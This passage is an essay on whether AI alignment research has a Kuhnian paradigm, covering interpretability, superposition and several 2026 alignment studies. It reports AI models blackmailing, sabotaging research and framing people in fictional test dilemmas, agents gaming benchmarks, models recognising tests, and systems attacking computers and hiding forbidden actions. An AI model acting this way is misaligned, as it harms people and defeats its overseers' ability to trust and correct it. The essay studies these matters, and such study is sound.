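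The premises hold for most current research, but the conclusion needs more support. Burfoot's planning researchers had common tests and scores too, but no working paradigm. The rival schools would also have to accept the puzzles that the new measures define, and people who did not set a test would have to regard a good score on it as a solution.

### A forecast about optics and computer science

In a 2022 forum exchange, one participant complained that experimental results drove everything in machine learning, while theory dominated AI safety so heavily that people in the field denied experiments could tell them much before it was too late. A second participant, who worried about AI taking power from people, expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent this to be empirical. This participant doubted most theoretical alignment research and thought results such as logical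 induction were much less valuable than the early arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. The people who made those arguments deserved a lot of credit, in this participant's view, but their share would probably resemble that of a founding chief executive, who often ends up with about 10% of the shares once the company has grown large.

A few heavily weighted votes pushed the comment's agreement score down to −16, which surprised a third participant. This person thought that even if the field most needed preparadigmatic theory in 2022, its needs would probably change as AI developed and people came to agree on more. Optics had changed in this way after 1800, and computer science after 1970. One of the people who had voted against the comment accepted this for the long run, but thought that five years of experiments had mostly made AI more capable and had achieved almost nothing for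 alignment, except in research on making networks transparent.

The forecast was right about the amount of experimental work. The historical comparison supports the optimistic conclusion less well, because in both sciences the theory came first. Kuhn credits Newton with giving optics its first paradigm about a century before 1800, and Alan Turing published his theory of computation in 1936. Before Franklin, researchers did many experiments on electricity without a paradigm, so a field can turn from theory to experiment without having matured.

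### What interpretability inherited from neuroscience

Mechanistic interpretability probably has the best claim to a paradigm of any part of alignment research. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that it has always had one. On this view, the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units.

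AI researchers and neuroscientists both hold that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, and that networks build abstract representations out of simpler ones. They also use similar methods. AI researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living cells in 1959. They switch off part of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning brain tissue. The two fields also share standards for what counts as a publishable finding. In 2005, neuroscientists published the discovery of a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 AI researchers published the discovery of one that responds to Donald Trump.

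Sharkey divides the subfield's history into two "waves", or small paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained any structure a person could understand, so finding some counted as a contribution. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

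A network with two neurons can keep track of three features by giving each its own pattern of activity:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron reacts to all three features, so studying that neuron alone reveals no single meaning. The network can still separate the features, because multiplying two patterns number by number and adding the products gives 1 if the patterns are the same and −0.5 if they differ. This works only if the features rarely occur together. If all three appear at equal strength, the patterns sum to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

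The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition in small networks. Researchers then adopted sparse dictionary learning, a method already familiar in neuroscience. It represents each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned directions, which in the example should be A, B and C. Early versions underestimated how active each entry was, and in 2024 several groups published fixes for this "shrinkage". This looks a lot like Kuhn's normal science, because researchers who shared a technique agreed that it had a particular fault and knew what would count as fixing it.

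Other problems have resisted such repairs. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists these anomalies:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, although the whole approach depends on features.
- Some features take up several dimensions, and nobody knows in general how to find them or where one ends.
- The theory does not explain why features lie where they do in relation to each other.
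- Small dictionaries miss features, while larger ones contain features that still aren't basic units.
- Features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, and a general feature can fail to appear where a more specific one has absorbed it.
- It is unclear what it means for one representation to extend over several layers of a network.
- Attempts to use the method for practical tasks have had mixed results.

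Sharkey thought that the last of these had set off a crisis by early 2025, after a discouraging study by Smith and others. In Kuhn's scheme, a field can't have a crisis until it has a paradigm, because an anomaly is a result that goes against what researchers had learned to expect. Sharkey admits that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress, and thinks it unfortunate that interpretability inherited its ideas. But he writes of the paradigm that "just because we're not happy with it doesn't mean it's not there".

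One commenter with a background in neuroscience found some of the parallels superficial, because biologists of every kind switch things on and off to see what happens, so the practice doesn't link interpretability to neuroscience in particular. The commenter agreed that computational neuroscience was the best candidate if interpretability had to have an existing paradigm other than machine learning, but called this a low bar. Sharkey concedes that the choice is subjective, and that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could validly call it preparadigmatic.

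*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. More than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere co-wrote this review of problems the field might prioritise. Early electricians could hardly have written such a list together. The review shows that researchers at different institutions recognise the same problems, though not that they would accept the same solutions.

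### A bad paradigm or no paradigm

In the comments under Sharkey's post, tsvibt asked what word people should use instead for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that really matter. Someone suggested saying that interpretability lacks good paradigms, as *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* (Tan, 2024) already had. tsvibt wanted a single term because such fields have enough in common to affect how people should do research and build institutions in them. tsvibt spelled the term out as "pre-good-relevant-paradigm", but the other person doubted that it meant anything more than "lacks good paradigms".

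Sharkey and tsvibt agree about nearly all the facts, but they use different tests for whether a field is preparadigmatic. Neither thinks interpretability has adequate concepts or denies that its researchers share methods. Sharkey, like Kuhn, asks whether researchers share concepts, methods and standards, whereas tsvibt also asks whether these are any good and whether they bear on the important problems. A field with an orderly paradigm could still count as preparadigmatic by tsvibt's test if it was studying the wrong thing. Another commenter, Adam Shai, asked whether the disagreement was only semantic, and Sharkey replied that he was not sure the question affected what anyone should do.

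This rests on one factual disagreement, about how far better concepts are from current ones. Shai points out that for several years researchers have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and he sees their limited progress as weak evidence that they lack the right framework. Sharkey expects the right framework to be closer to current ideas than Shai does, and thinks the slow history of neuroscience doesn't show how far from those ideas researchers should search.

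His own candidate is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of its activity. The parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Each part is a "mechanism", and a feature is any property of an input that sets off a mechanism. In theory this gives a definition of a feature and explains several other anomalies, though Sharkey says the methods are not yet robust enough to show this in practice. Shai rewrote the argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found it read much the same, so he doubted that the change was fundamental.

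A thought experiment that circulates in this debate shows what a more distant concept might look like. In it, researchers find a component that becomes more active both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so they conclude that it must be polysemantic. A physicist would recognise that it tracks entropy, which rises in both cases. People who lacked the concept of entropy could collect examples for years, and even predict the component's behaviour fairly well, without seeing that it had one meaning.

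### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, whose 2021 guide told newcomers how to work without a paradigm, published a postmortem of the field in December 2024. He had hoped that alignment would become paradigmatic and then progress much faster, but by then he had all but given up that hope. He granted that some paradigm had begun to form, but he thought the ideas that had spread were about easy problems and that most researchers were working on what was easy to study rather than what mattered most. The postmortem assumed this view and did not try to convince those who disagreed.

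In Wentworth's explanation, someone worried about AI looks at the central difficulties and finds no way to make progress on them. Without quite deciding to, they turn to a more tractable problem and find a reason why it helps. The field then selects for this work, because tractable problems yield results, which attract attention, money and recruits. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people able to make progress on the hard parts, such as those with advanced training in physics.

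This selection can be strong even if nobody is dishonest or lazy, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 people work on the central problems and 50 on easier ones, that 10% of the first group and 60% of the second produce a visible result each year, and that newcomers choose a group in proportion to its visible results. The first group produces 5 results and the second produces 30, so 86% of newcomers choose the easier problems. If 100 people join, 64 people will be working on the central problems and 136 on the easier ones, and 93% of the next newcomers will choose the easier problems.

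However, researchers would also move towards the easier problems if those were the right ones to work on. This happens in healthy sciences too, and Kuhn thought that paradigms succeed partly by directing people to problems they can solve. The growth of experimental research therefore can't show that the field is streetlighting. Wentworth needs a separate argument that the easier problems are not the ones that matter, and for that he relied on earlier criticisms of particular agendas.

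Some people who favour experiments accept part of his complaint. The commenter who in 2022 expected most of the work to be empirical was also disappointed by much of the existing empirical work. The people doing it, the commenter thought, often focused on less central difficulties. One interpretability researcher has described living in a "bubble", where people drift towards esoteric topics that make sense within the subfield but have little to do with important problems outside it.

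The same 2022 commenter also answered the charge by questioning how readers judge this research. A critic had said that papers on training models with human feedback taught them almost nothing about alignment. The commenter replied that each such paper is mainly a step towards a technique people will need to be very good at later, such as having AI systems point out dangers in each other's work, rather than a source of insights for readers, and that early steps usually look boring. In the same way, a company benefits from learning to manage its staff well even if its account of the process adds nothing to economic theory. This is a reasonable defence of dull results, but it only helps if the technique still works on the systems people are worried about. The commenter wasn't sure that researchers were picking the right techniques.

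### Ten failures and an agreed score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give an unusually clear example of a puzzle with a scoring rule. They assigned AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), obeying disguised harmful requests, and cheating on a task by exploiting how it is scored.

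For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing a method, training the model for about 30 minutes and having a separate program score it. They could see each other's results but not the test questions. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

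(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, would score 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from each failure's three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so the agents gained little by neglecting one test. Any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities was disqualified.

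The agents' best method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, even on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents because the humans got one attempt and no chance to revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and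 partly reflects luck. The human ideas were also a weak baseline, since on three of the seven failures none scored above zero without harming the model's abilities.

When Chen and colleagues gave the agents human ideas to start from, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction. They needed no human guidance because the benchmarks supplied a rule for judging solutions and reason to expect that a solution existed, both of which Kuhn thought a puzzle needs. The agents could also exploit the rules, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test.

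The result therefore shows an accepted puzzle with an accepted standard, at least among people who do empirical work on current models. Chen and colleagues don't extend the claim to alignment as a whole. They chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing a system whose work people can't judge or finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. Wentworth could accept all their numbers and reply that they had only shown which problems are easy to study.

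In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues try to make one of the harder problems measurable. They had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score, "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined research, at a cost of about $18,000. But calculating the score requires correct answers, and nobody will have them for the judgements that people most want to delegate to a superhuman system. Someone who doubts that the weaker model is a good stand-in for people has no reason to accept a score of 0.97 as evidence that the problem is solved.

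### Training that stops at the test

A good test score means less if the model has learned to behave well only on that test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The most obvious remedy was to train it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI declines to do wrong.

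| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI often reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training models on dilemmas like those in the test clearly improved their behaviour on it, especially when the examples included reasons. But it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training.

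The advice data matched the best result on the test with about a 28th of the data, though it looked less relevant because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. The model trained on it also did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

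Kutasov and colleagues also proposed a cause. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when it acted on its own in an unfamiliar setting, it may have fallen back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. If so, it should behave worse when the story gives the AI another name, and it did. It should also behave better after training on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on such stories together with documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

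This research resembles a mature science more than the scores alone suggest. The hypothesis about fallback behaviour does a little of what Kuhn expected of theory in a mature field, since it helps explain a technique's limits and suggests how to improve it. But it is still far from a theory that could predict which training will carry over, and several of the main findings surprised Kutasov and colleagues.

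The two studies probably got different results because they trained on different things. The automated researchers' methods generalised when the agents had to improve several unlike benchmarks at once, but when the agents had only one benchmark, the result was narrow, as in the other study. Both studies suggest that a model trained against one kind of test tends to learn that test. This doesn't establish how many kinds of test are enough, or whether any number would cover situations that nobody can yet build.

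Forum readers disagreed about what the advice training had done. One was surprised that it worked and counted it as good news for the view that language models will extend good behaviour correctly by themselves. Another suggested that the training might simply have made the model more likely to think its alignment was being tested. Both explanations fit the lower rate of blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training data predated this evaluation's publication, so the models could not have recognised the scenario itself, but they could still have suspected they were being tested.

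*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same kind of misbehaviour and reported a related result. The team trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then generalise to different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. A second team had taken up the same puzzle and judged its success by the same sort of test, as one would expect in normal science. But the teams are hardly rival schools, because Kutasov and one of his co-authors, Samuel Marks, advised the second project, and both groups worked at or with Anthropic.

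### How two interpretability teams changed their standards

In the year and a half after Sharkey's post, the crisis he described led to a change of approach at Google DeepMind, but not to a third wave. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the company's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example was a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested, which is directly relevant to the forum reader's worry about the advice training.

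Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, but over the past year had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what they write may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the systems were "thinking".

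Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The Kutasov experiments showed the same pattern. Lindsey's account comes from a team with access to the models' internal workings, but the team is at the same company, so the account isn't independent confirmation. It does suggest that seven months of further work had not turned the advice data into a general remedy.

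Lindsey and Nanda both co-wrote the 2025 list of open problems. Within two years, both of their teams had begun to judge results by whether they helped with a practical task, rather than by how faithfully they described a network's components. This change fits Sharkey's diagnosis of a crisis, since researchers in a settled subfield rarely reconsider what they are trying to achieve. It fits equally well with the view that interpretability is becoming a branch of engineering, where people keep whatever works and worry less about what a feature is. Researchers can do this work without resolving the anomalies on Sharkey's list, which may never be resolved.

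The shift also somewhat weakens the charge of streetlighting. In 2018, experiments on existing systems relied on guesses about what future systems might do wrong. Systems now deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can directly study some of the misbehaviour that people wanted to prevent. Wentworth worries about systems that could defeat all human oversight, and it is not yet known whether the same methods will work on those.

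### Whether the schools accept each other's results

Most people who still use the label do conceptual work. Dovetail and AFFINE's organisers apply it to alignment as a whole, and tsvibt applies it to interpretability as well. Leading empirical researchers seldom argue against it, and Sharkey's post is unusual in doing so even for one subfield. More often, they don't address it. Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, say that progress is limited by the number of human researchers and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They evidently believe the field already knows what work additional researchers should do. By contrast, Nate Soares said in 2023 that extra researchers hardly sped each other up.

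The three results of 2026 support that belief for part of the field. Researchers who study current models share a set of puzzles and, for well-measured failures, a standard. Baig and colleagues found that they agree much less about what to try next, but that may be true of any research frontier. Kuhn later held that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners, so a small experimental community could have its own paradigm within a larger field that has none.

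The evidence doesn't show that researchers in other schools have switched. The ten benchmarks don't show how a goal could stay fixed under unlimited search, so they give an agent-foundations researcher no more reason to switch than a better measurement of conduction gave an electrician who studied attraction. On Kwa's reading of Kuhn, a solution would have to impress people who reject the assumptions behind it, and closing a gap on a sycophancy test has not done that.

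Poor generalisation is a more promising candidate for a problem that everyone shares. Experimenters keep running into it, and it is close to what Soares feared in 2018, that training a system to pursue one target might produce a system that pursues another. People in nearly every school would be interested in a theory that predicted, from a model's training, how it would behave in situations unlike those in its training, and that proved right on cases its critics chose. So far the schools agree that training often fails to carry over to new situations, but they interpret this differently. Some attribute it to gaps in the training data, and others take it as a sign that nobody knows what a trained system's goals are.
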